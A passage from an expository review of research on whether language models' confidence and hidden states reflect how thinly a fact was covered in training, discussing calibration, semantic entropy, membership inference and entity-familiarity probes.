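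The jump in answers labelled uncertain is also hard to interpret, because Ni and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each set of questions to maximise agreement. When nearly all answers are wrong, the best cutoff labels nearly all of them uncertain, even if the probabilities have hardly moved. Asking the models whether they are uncertain requires no cutoff. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was uncertain on 23% of parent questions and 56% of child questions, and the Instruct version on 36% and 60%. The models' confidence therefore did change in some way with the direction of the question, but the study doesn't establish how far the output probabilities fell, or that the amount of training text was the cause.

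### Other reasons for a low probability

The two directions also differ because a person has one mother but may have several children. Suppose a model knows all four children of a well-documented parent and gives each name a probability of 0.25. The entropy of its answer is two bits. For an obscure parent with one recorded child, the entropy could be close to zero, so the model would look less certain about the better-covered family. A test that expects one particular child may also mark the other three as mistakes.

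Different wordings of one answer have a similar effect. A model might put all its probability on someone being born on 7 March, but split it into 0.5 for "7 March", 0.4 for "March 7" and 0.1 for "the seventh of March". The entropy over these strings is about 1.4 bits, all of which comes from the choice of wording.

Common words can make unsupported text look well supported. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across half a billion tokens, mostly from worked solutions to reasoning problems, the models gave rarer tokens lower probabilities on average. Most of the difference appeared when the rest of the text was largely hidden, and with enough context even rare tokens were fairly easy to predict. They counted how often each token appeared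 in post-training data, so their result concerns rare tokens, not rarely documented facts. Still, a model could assign a low probability to the first token of an unusual surname even when many documents give that surname as the answer.

The classical Chinese model shows how large this effect can be. Its average perplexity on a general set of classical prompts was 229, three times the figure for fabricated history. Historical records repeat the same reign dates, titles and verbs, which makes even a fabricated entry easy to predict. A perplexity cutoff high enough to accept the average classical prompt would therefore accept most of the fabricated entries. Perplexity comparisons are much more reliable between texts of the same form.

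### Facts planted a set number of times

Researchers can remove these confounds by inventing the facts and deciding how often the model sees each one. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, wrote biographies of made-up people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. They split the people into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in training. They drew names and details at random, so the groups differ systematically only in exposure. They tested a fact by giving the model the start of a sentence from one of the biography templates, ending just before the detail, and checking the next token.

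In one set of runs, models trained on a billion tokens of mostly educational web text with the biographies of 20,000 people mixed in. The models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall climbed from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. This is good evidence that exposure itself drives recall, since common words and fame cannot explain the rise. But the number of exposures needed is specific to the setup, because the study's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the test sentences used wording from training.

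Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in how the numerical format used for training affects how well models learn rare facts. Models trained with 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall on biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many in web text. Overall validation loss rose by only 0.5% and 2%, respectively. So two models with the same training data and nearly the same average performance at predicting text can learn different amounts from the same number of exposures.

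They recorded the loss on the tokens of the correct detail, which measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer rather than how sure it is of whatever answer it gives. On biographies alone, 4-bit training lowered this probability most for rarely seen facts. It raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times, which roughly halves the typical probability of a correct token, and by at most 0.07 for facts seen 32 times or more.

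The probability a model gives the right answer doesn't determine how it distributes the rest. Suppose two models each give 0.01 to the correct city. One spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over 99 other cities, and the other puts it all on one wrong city. Both have the same loss, but the first model's entropy is 6.6 bits and the second's is 0.08 bits, so only the first model's probabilities would show that its answer is a guess.

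Training on a fact can also affect a model's yes-or-no answers before it affects what the model writes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, with ten rewordings of each. All the models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. At some points in training, they judged answers well above chance while producing almost none correctly. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have learned something about the right one.

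Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented events, the models could neither recognise nor produce the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could also produce it. Davidson and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and inferred coverage from the topic and year instead of counting it.

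The order of training matters as well as the amount, so a total count of exposures would not capture the effects of order. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer in the training text, the models began to write the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. Training on unrelated facts sharply reduced the models' ability to produce the original facts, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

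### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from a model's responses, whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version computes the text's average log-probability and classifies the text as training data if that average is above a cutoff.

After about five passes through the same million sentences, LeBrun and colleagues' model gave those sentences their true probabilities but still underestimated the probabilities of new ones. This gap would help to identify the training sentences. It should be smaller for a model that goes through a much larger collection only once or twice. Near-copies and predictable text make training sentences even harder to identify, because they let a model complete passages it wasn't trained on, as Liu and colleagues' retrained model did with passages deleted from its training data.

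Membership inference with an AUROC close to 0.5 on a model's pretraining data has failed to detect the effect of individual documents, but the model's output probabilities can still follow training support. If one biography of Dante is in the training data and another is held back, the model should give "Ravenna" a high probability in both, because thousands of other documents state where he died. The two texts differ in membership but have the same training support, so membership inference can fail on them while the model's probabilities still separate Dante from someone obscure. The classical Chinese prompts are a real example, because the model's perplexity separated the real prompts from the fabricated ones even though the complete real prompts were almost as absent from the training data.

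A near-chance result is more worrying for facts with very little support. If training on a document once doesn't detectably change its probability, output probability may not separate a fact the model saw once from one it never saw. Two other results are consistent with this. Lu and Zhang found that facts seen up to eight times were rarely learned, and in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a single extra training step had a tiny effect.

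But a membership score averages over a whole document, so it could miss a change at the one token that gives a birth date. A fairer test of a single fact would compare the probability of that token in two otherwise identical models, one trained with the document and one without it.

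## Is a model's confidence calibrated where training data was thin?

A model's output probabilities can fall for rarely seen facts and still not fall far enough. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about well-documented subjects and 500 about obscure ones, and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It gets 475 of the well-documented questions right (95%) and 325 of the obscure ones (65%). Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 15 points underconfident on well-documented subjects and 15 points overconfident on obscure ones. Because all its scores are equal, its AUROC is 0.5 both for separating well-documented from obscure subjects and for separating correct from incorrect answers.

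Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but gives 95% to every dense answer and 65% to every sparse one. It is also calibrated overall, and its scores separate the two halves perfectly. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.73 rather than 1.0, because right and wrong answers within each half get the same score. Calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is zero for both models.

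Errors cancel like this in real models too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, estimated the average gap between correctness and confidence for each kind of question:

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f(X)$ is the confidence. In the example above, $\delta$ is +0.15 for the first model's dense half and −0.15 for its sparse half. The researchers trained a small network to place questions with similar gaps close together, averaged the gaps over neighbours, and checked the resulting regions on held-out questions. They did this for 12 base models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Standard corrections,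 which rescale all scores by a single rule, improved overall calibration but often made it worse where it had been good.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not compare the regions with counts of training text, so their results don't show that the overconfident regions are the sparsely trained ones.

### Measuring confidence by asking again

Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning can keep differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. Suppose we sample ten answers to the question of where a painter was born. Four are "Florence", three are "He was born in Florence", two are "Rome" and one is "Siena". The entropy over the four strings is 1.85 bits. Grouping the two Florence answers leaves three meanings with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 1.16 bits. The model's confidence in Florence, measured by agreement, is 70%.

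Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning and $s$ is one of the strings in it. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and GPT-3.5 made that judgement in the main experiments. When a model's output probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$, as in the Florence example. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

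Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across five sets of questions and six post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with ten sampled answers per question. Entropy over strings and a classifier trained on the models' final hidden states each reached 0.69.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) provides another comparison, a method called P(True). The model is shown several of its own sampled answers and asked whether one of them is true. The probability it gives to "true" is the confidence score. P(True) reached 0.70 in this test, although it improved with model size. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly.

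Farquhar and colleagues also tested semantic entropy on people who probably appear rarely in training data. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online, and labelled 150 claims in them as true or false. They turned each claim into questions that it would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They did this instead of resampling whole sentences because one version might describe the person's family and the next their career. The entropy of the answers identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The test had no comparison group of famous people, so it shows that the signal works on fairly obscure subjects but not how it changes with training support.

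The method detects only errors that vary between samples, so it misses falsehoods that the model learned from its training data. It can also group answers wrongly. When asked when a British satellite service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply as a likely invention.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

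*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right, which an AUROC of 0.79 does not show. It defines semantic confidence as the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the largest group's answer is correct 70% of the time.

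It is not obvious why training on tokens would produce this. Their explanation starts from a model that is miscalibrated. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. We could then change its probability for each answer string $z$ as follows:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau} \ \text{ if } z \text{ is in the largest group, and } \ \tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

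With $\tau = -0.44$, the confidence drops from 70% to 60%, and the average loss for the choice of meaning on these questions falls from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss, where $\tau$ may depend only on the confidence.

The next step is to assume that training a base model leaves no improvement in loss that the model could easily have learned. Image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new data starts to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before that point.

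The last step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. To make "Florence" less likely as the final answer, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it has to be able to compute how likely each final answer is before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these likelihoods are available throughout the answer, the adjustment takes only a small additional computation, but they don't prove that training will find that computation.

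This explanation predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict good calibration for models trained with reinforcement learning, because they are no longer minimising the same loss, or for models that reason step by step, because they often can't predict the final answer before working through the problem.

### What happened in 650 experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered either briefly, in a word or phrase, or in a full sentence. On the mathematics problems, they also answered after written reasoning. Each model answered each question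 50 times, and another language model grouped the answers where simple text matching wasn't enough.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration did not improve with accuracy, and it was about as good for full sentences as for single words. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify.

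They also trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to give each model's final answers to GSM8K questions immediately, without the reasoning. Where an add-on could reproduce the model's own distribution of answers, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the test covered only one model family and one set of problems.

The results count against a possibility the theory of hallucination left open, that a model would give a random birthday with 100% confidence for each person absent from its training data. Almost none of those answers would be correct. Kalai and Vempala's singleton-rate bound still applies, but a well-calibrated model's invented answers to the same question should tend to differ.

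SimpleQA is the most relevant of the four datasets to thin training data, because it consists of questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Base models were well calibrated on it too. But hard questions aren't always about topics with little training data, and opposite errors could cancel out in the SimpleQA average, as in the two-halves example.

If the first model in that example changed its confidence from 80% everywhere to 95% on one half and 65% on the other, its average loss from being right or wrong would fall from 0.72 to 0.61 bits per question. That reduction is over three times the one in the 70% example, so the theory suggests that training should correct the errors if the model can easily distinguish the two halves. Nakkiran and colleagues make this argument about different datasets, which are easy to tell apart. For dense and sparse subjects, the argument implies that calibration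 depends on whether the model computes something that differs between them early enough to affect the answer.

The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Calibration after post-training

Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which kind of post-training was responsible. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce the kinds of replies that people or other models prefer. The theory predicts this pattern, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as base training, but the comparison covers only one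 model lineage.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found the same.

Post-training does not always harm calibration. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, models answered each question 100 times. In every model tested, the answers given more often were more accurate, and for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. This model is post-trained and reasons step by step, so it meets neither of the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration. Their theory allows this result but does not explain it.

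A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. All six models in the main semantic entropy experiments were post-trained, and the score still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well. If a model is right only 60% of the time when 90% of its samples agree, a developer who has measured this on enough questions can correct the 90% to 60%. Making a separate correction for subjects with little training data would require knowing which subjects those are.

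Developers can also train for calibration directly. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then used reinforcement learning to reward text that lets a reader give calibrated answers to related questions. The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This method trains the confidence a model states, which can improve without any change in how often its sampled answers agree.

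### Cancelling the effect of wording

Sampling is expensive, and it needs a question with an answer to repeat. A method that scores a finished statement from its probability avoids both problems, but it has to correct for the effect of unusual words. Srey and colleagues compute the probability of the same claim $y$ twice, once after text that introduces a true statement and once after text that introduces a false one. The difference in log-probability is the evidence that the claim is true, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

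$$\hat\eta(y) = \sigma\big(\log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y) + \alpha\big)$$

$q_1$ and $q_0$ are the probabilities after the "true" and "false" introductions, and $\alpha$ is the log-odds that a claim is true before seeing it, which is zero if half of all claims are true. For example, if a claim with rare names has an average log-probability per token of −3.0 after the first introduction and −3.4 after the second, and a claim in everyday words has averages of −1.0 and −1.4, both differences are 0.4. Both claims therefore get a confidence of 0.60, although the claim with rare names has a much lower raw probability per token.

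Srey and colleagues also derive how much this cancellation can help. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same mean, a standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$, and $\alpha$ is correct, then the calibration error (measured here as a root mean square) is at most

$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $s = 1$, the bound is 0.35 for uncorrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9.

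They tested 12 base models and their post-trained versions on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Comparing the two probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.69 across all languages, while using each alone gave 0.63 and 0.60. The comparison also had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods tested, at 0.115. But the results by language are less impressive. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. The last row shows what a method would score if it gave every statement 50% and half the statements were true.

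| Language | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.71 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.58 |
| 50% for every statement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The method's calibration error was lowest in Hindi and Thai, where it was worst at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Its scores in those languages were mostly close to 50%, which keeps calibration error low when half the statements are true. In the other six languages, the plain probability of the whole statement had a lower calibration error than the method. Post-training similarly reduced calibration error, from 0.140 in base models to 0.088 in post-trained models prompted in their chat format, but AUROC also fell, from 0.74 to 0.65.

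The method also depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ stayed at zero and the share of false statements was far from half, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. This matters for subjects with little training data, because a model's claims about them are probably false more often, and a user would rarely know how much more often.

How much training text a language has is only a rough proxy for how much a subject has, since a model may have learned the same facts from English text. Srey and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its evidence score for each Hindi statement matched its score for the English translation. On held-out Hindi statements, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for English. So missing facts probably don't explain all of the weakness in Hindi. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) offers similar evidence from more than 100 languages.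 Confidence in English was best calibrated at a model's final layer, but for nearly all other languages, a somewhat earlier layer was better calibrated than the final one.

### Confidence in popular wrong answers

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on popularity. Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The films were the best-known subjects and the players the least known. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and also counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

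The average token probability of wrong answers was 0.78 for films and 0.74 for players, so confidence in errors was almost as high for the obscure subjects. This is partly because the average includes the later tokens of names, which are easy to predict. When Ni and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between samples instead, wrong answers averaged 0.32 for films and 0.34 for players. The choice of measure therefore affected confidence in wrong answers much more than the subject's popularity did. The comparison is rough because the three kinds of question differ in more than popularity, and Ni and colleagues tested only three of the models on the basketball questions.

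The popularity of the answer mattered more. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, about 40% to 70% of its answers, depending on the dataset, were more popular than the correct ones, and 20% to 40% appeared with the subject on more pages than the correct answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of shared pages in all six models, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.66. Basketball players showed no clear relationship, probably because most players and cities shared only about one page, so the number varied little. A model can therefore be overconfident when the correct fact is rare in its training data but a related wrong answer is common.

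Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to predict correctness from average token probability, with and without the count of shared pages. Without the count, the network reduced the calibration error from 0.36 to 0.05 but left the AUROC at 0.84. Adding the count raised the AUROC to 0.88. So average token probability lacks some information about training support that helps predict errors, though the count added little for basketball players, for whom the data was thinnest.

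*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports a more extreme pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models chose more popular options, their accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, but their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. An accuracy of 0.03 is far worse than guessing, so the test probably used famous names as wrong options. Accuracy should drop much less on ordinary questions. When "none of the above" was correct, models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier work in which errors increased as knowledge became less popular, but confidence did not fall in proportion.

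None of the studies led by Ni, Nakkiran, Kobalczyk and Srey tested a frontier model released in 2026 or sorted answers by counts from a model's actual training data. The closest result for recent commercial models comes from the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. It suggests that agreement between samples is still informative in those models, but the experiment did not measure whether it was equally reliable for well-documented and obscure subjects.

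## Do hidden states separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones?

The output probability of an answer depends on the information stored in the model, but also on how common the words are and how many answers would be acceptable. Hidden states hold far more detail. In Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model, every token has a list of 4,096 numbers at each of about 50 layers. A probe might therefore detect information about a subject that the probabilities obscure, even before the model generates any text. But hidden states also reflect spelling, language and topic, so a probe can separate famous names from obscure ones for reasons that have little to do with how much training data covered them.

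### Famous, obscure and invented names

Bielik is a family of models built for Polish. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 well-known names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 fabricated names. The well-known athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the fabricated names were in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt asked, in Polish, for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was. Brzezinka recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

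Besides training probes on the hidden states, Brzezinka tried two measures that need no training. They describe how concentrated the activity is among the units inside a layer, on the idea that recalling something should involve fewer units than making it up. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, the measures are

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad\text{where}\quad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

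The sum of squares is 0.25 when four units are equally active and 1 when a single unit has all the activity. With activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.58.

The AUROCs for athletes were as follows, using the better of the two concentration measures for each comparison:

| Model | Known vs fabricated, probe | Known vs fabricated, concentration | Known vs obscure, concentration | Obscure vs fabricated, concentration |
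|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Across all four lists, concentration separated known names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00.

Each figure comes from the best of dozens of layers, and with only 84 names some layer will do well by luck. To see how well, Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and picked the best layer again each time. Only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded about 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and method. Choosing the layer on half the names and testing it on the other half still gave 0.93 to 0.99. The concentration measures also depend on how strongly extreme activations are clipped. On the smallest model, the chosen setting was the best of four, and the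 others gave at most 0.91. The figures for concentration may therefore be a little high, but luck can't explain the separation.

The models' answers hardly reflected this difference. Each model answered five times about each of the 126 athletes, and another language model sorted the 2,520 answers. It found two refusals, one hedged answer and 2,517 direct assertions, although two-thirds of the questions were about people who were obscure or did not exist. The prompt's demand for a single sentence may discourage refusals, but it doesn't prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4 12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 fabricated ones, compared with 7 of the 42 well-known ones. So models with similar internal information can behave very differently.

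Brzezinka chose the well-known names by fame and did not count how often they appear in Bielik's training data. Fame is a safe enough proxy for frequency when comparing famous people with obscure ones, but the study can't show how much training text must mention a name before the model treats it as familiar.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested whether a model uses its familiarity signal. They looked for individual components of the hidden state that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names, then changed those components. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all old models now.

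They found the components with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. It approximates a hidden state $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is one of the directions and $a_j(x)$ is how active it is, which is zero for nearly all of them. The training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the number of active directions. This pushes the autoencoder towards directions that each stand for one recognisable property, such as a topic or a language. Researchers call these directions features.

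Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got everything wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what the model could answer, and lucky guesses may have put some names in the wrong group.

For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90% of known players and 15% of unknown ones would score 0.75 for players. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They excluded features that were often active on random text. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers. In the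 smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

To switch a feature on, they added its direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They set $\alpha$ so that the addition was about twice the size of the hidden state. This is a strong intervention, so they also added ten random features at the same strength for comparison. They tested the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. Switching on the unknown-entity feature made it refuse nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Switching on the known-entity feature reduced refusals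 slightly, and the model then made up details about Wilson Brown.

They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals dropped sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because removing a direction doesn't push the hidden state far outside its usual range. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

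The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. That would fit the Bielik results, where the signal is strong but its connection to refusal seems to be missing.

The features also affected how the model looked up facts. Transformer models contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads carry facts about a subject from its name to the place where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Switching on the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names.

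The features had a small effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The features shifted that preference in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

### Could a probe be reading odd spelling?

Fabricated names are rare strings, and a rare string might cause unusual activity regardless of what the model has learned about the person. Brzezinka matched the lengths of known and fabricated names only roughly, but the number of tokens in an athlete's name separated them only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. Names can look odd in other ways too, so the comparison between known and obscure athletes is a better test because all of those names are real. The signal there was as strong as in the comparison with fabricated names.

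The comparison between obscure and fabricated athletes suggests that spelling still has some effect. The models should have learned almost nothing about either group, yet concentration separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, and the probes did so with 0.82 to 0.91. Some of the obscure athletes may have appeared in the training data a few times, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

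In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested how well spelling alone separates real names from fabricated ones. The test used 1,200 real Polish names, from very popular to almost unknown, and 240 fabricated ones. A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters reached an AUROC of up to 0.79, while probes on the largest model from each of four families reached 0.86 to 0.93. The probes had information that the spelling classifier lacked, but an AUROC of 0.86 is not strong evidence of familiarity when spelling alone reaches 0.79.

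In the Bielik study, Brzezinka also ran the same names through two Gemma-4 models, which are multilingual rather than built around Polish and so should know the names less well. Concentration separated well-known from fabricated cities and writers almost as well as in Bielik (0.92 to 1.00), but it reached only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland. The signal weakened most for the people Gemma was least likely to have read about, which would not be expected if it came only from odd spelling. Gemma splits names into different tokens than Bielik does, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

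The same objection applies to some of Ferrando and colleagues' examples. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", an obvious misspelling. But spelling can't explain why it was also active on "20 Angry Men", which differs from the title of a famous film only in its number. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. These are real titles, so they are a fairer sample than made-up names, although some may match older songs.

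The problem is more serious when the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from different years. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to tell whether a query was in a model's training data. They couldn't search the training data of Llama 2 7B, so they used dates. They counted BBC headlines from 2020 as "seen", because the model's training data very likely covered those stories, and headlines from 2024, after its release, as "unseen". Each query was "Tell more details about the news" followed by a headline. The probe, a small network applied to the hidden state at the query's last token, was right about 80% of the time.

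Ji and colleagues matched the two groups for length and general meaning. But news from 2020 and 2024 still differs in its politicians, companies and events, so a probe that had learned to recognise the year would score well even if the hidden states held no signal of whether the model had seen a story. Ji and colleagues report no result for a classifier that reads only the headlines, which would show how well the text alone separates the two years. They also could not confirm that any particular story was in the training data. The result is consistent with a familiarity signal, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of real Polish names from the same period.

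### Could it be the wording of the question?

The questions in each of Brzezinka's lists differed only in the name, so wording can't explain why known and unknown names differ within a list. The same goes for Ji and colleagues' headlines. Ferrando and colleagues read their features from the hidden state at the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so the words after the name could not have affected that state.

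Wording may affect how well a probe works on a new kind of question. In the Bielik study, probes that Brzezinka trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on another, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. But in the 7B model, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.64 on athletes. The Polish questions began with "who is" for people and "what is" for cities, so the drop could have come from the wording or from a real difference between people and places.

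Brzezinka then repeated the test for cities and writers with a question that suits both, "What do you know about [name]?" Probes trained on writers now separated known from fabricated cities almost perfectly in all four models (AUROC 0.999 or higher). Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, with AUROCs from 0.98 in the smallest model down to 0.82 in the largest. The wording therefore explains why probes trained on writers had failed on cities, but it doesn't fully explain why probes trained on cities had failed on writers.

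The follow-up changed the language of the questions but not the Polish names in them. For Bielik and Gemma-4, probes trained on questions in one language kept at least 96% of their AUROC on questions in the other. However, the test reused the names from training, which could have helped the probes. With new names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. A probe that works on one model's quiz questions may need retraining for a different model or a different style of question.

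### From hidden states to counts of training text

Fame, release dates and correct answers are indirect measures of training support. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. They searched the roughly two trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for about 10,000 subjects and answers, covering 24 relations such as a country's capital or a person's mother.

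They compared these counts with how simply the model's hidden states link a subject to its answer. Consider "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". At a middle layer, the last token of the name has a hidden state $s$. At the final layer, the last token of the prompt has a hidden state $o$, from which the model computes the probability of "trumpet". The layers in between turn $s$ into $o$ through a complicated calculation. A linear relational embedding replaces that calculation with one formula for all musicians:

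$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

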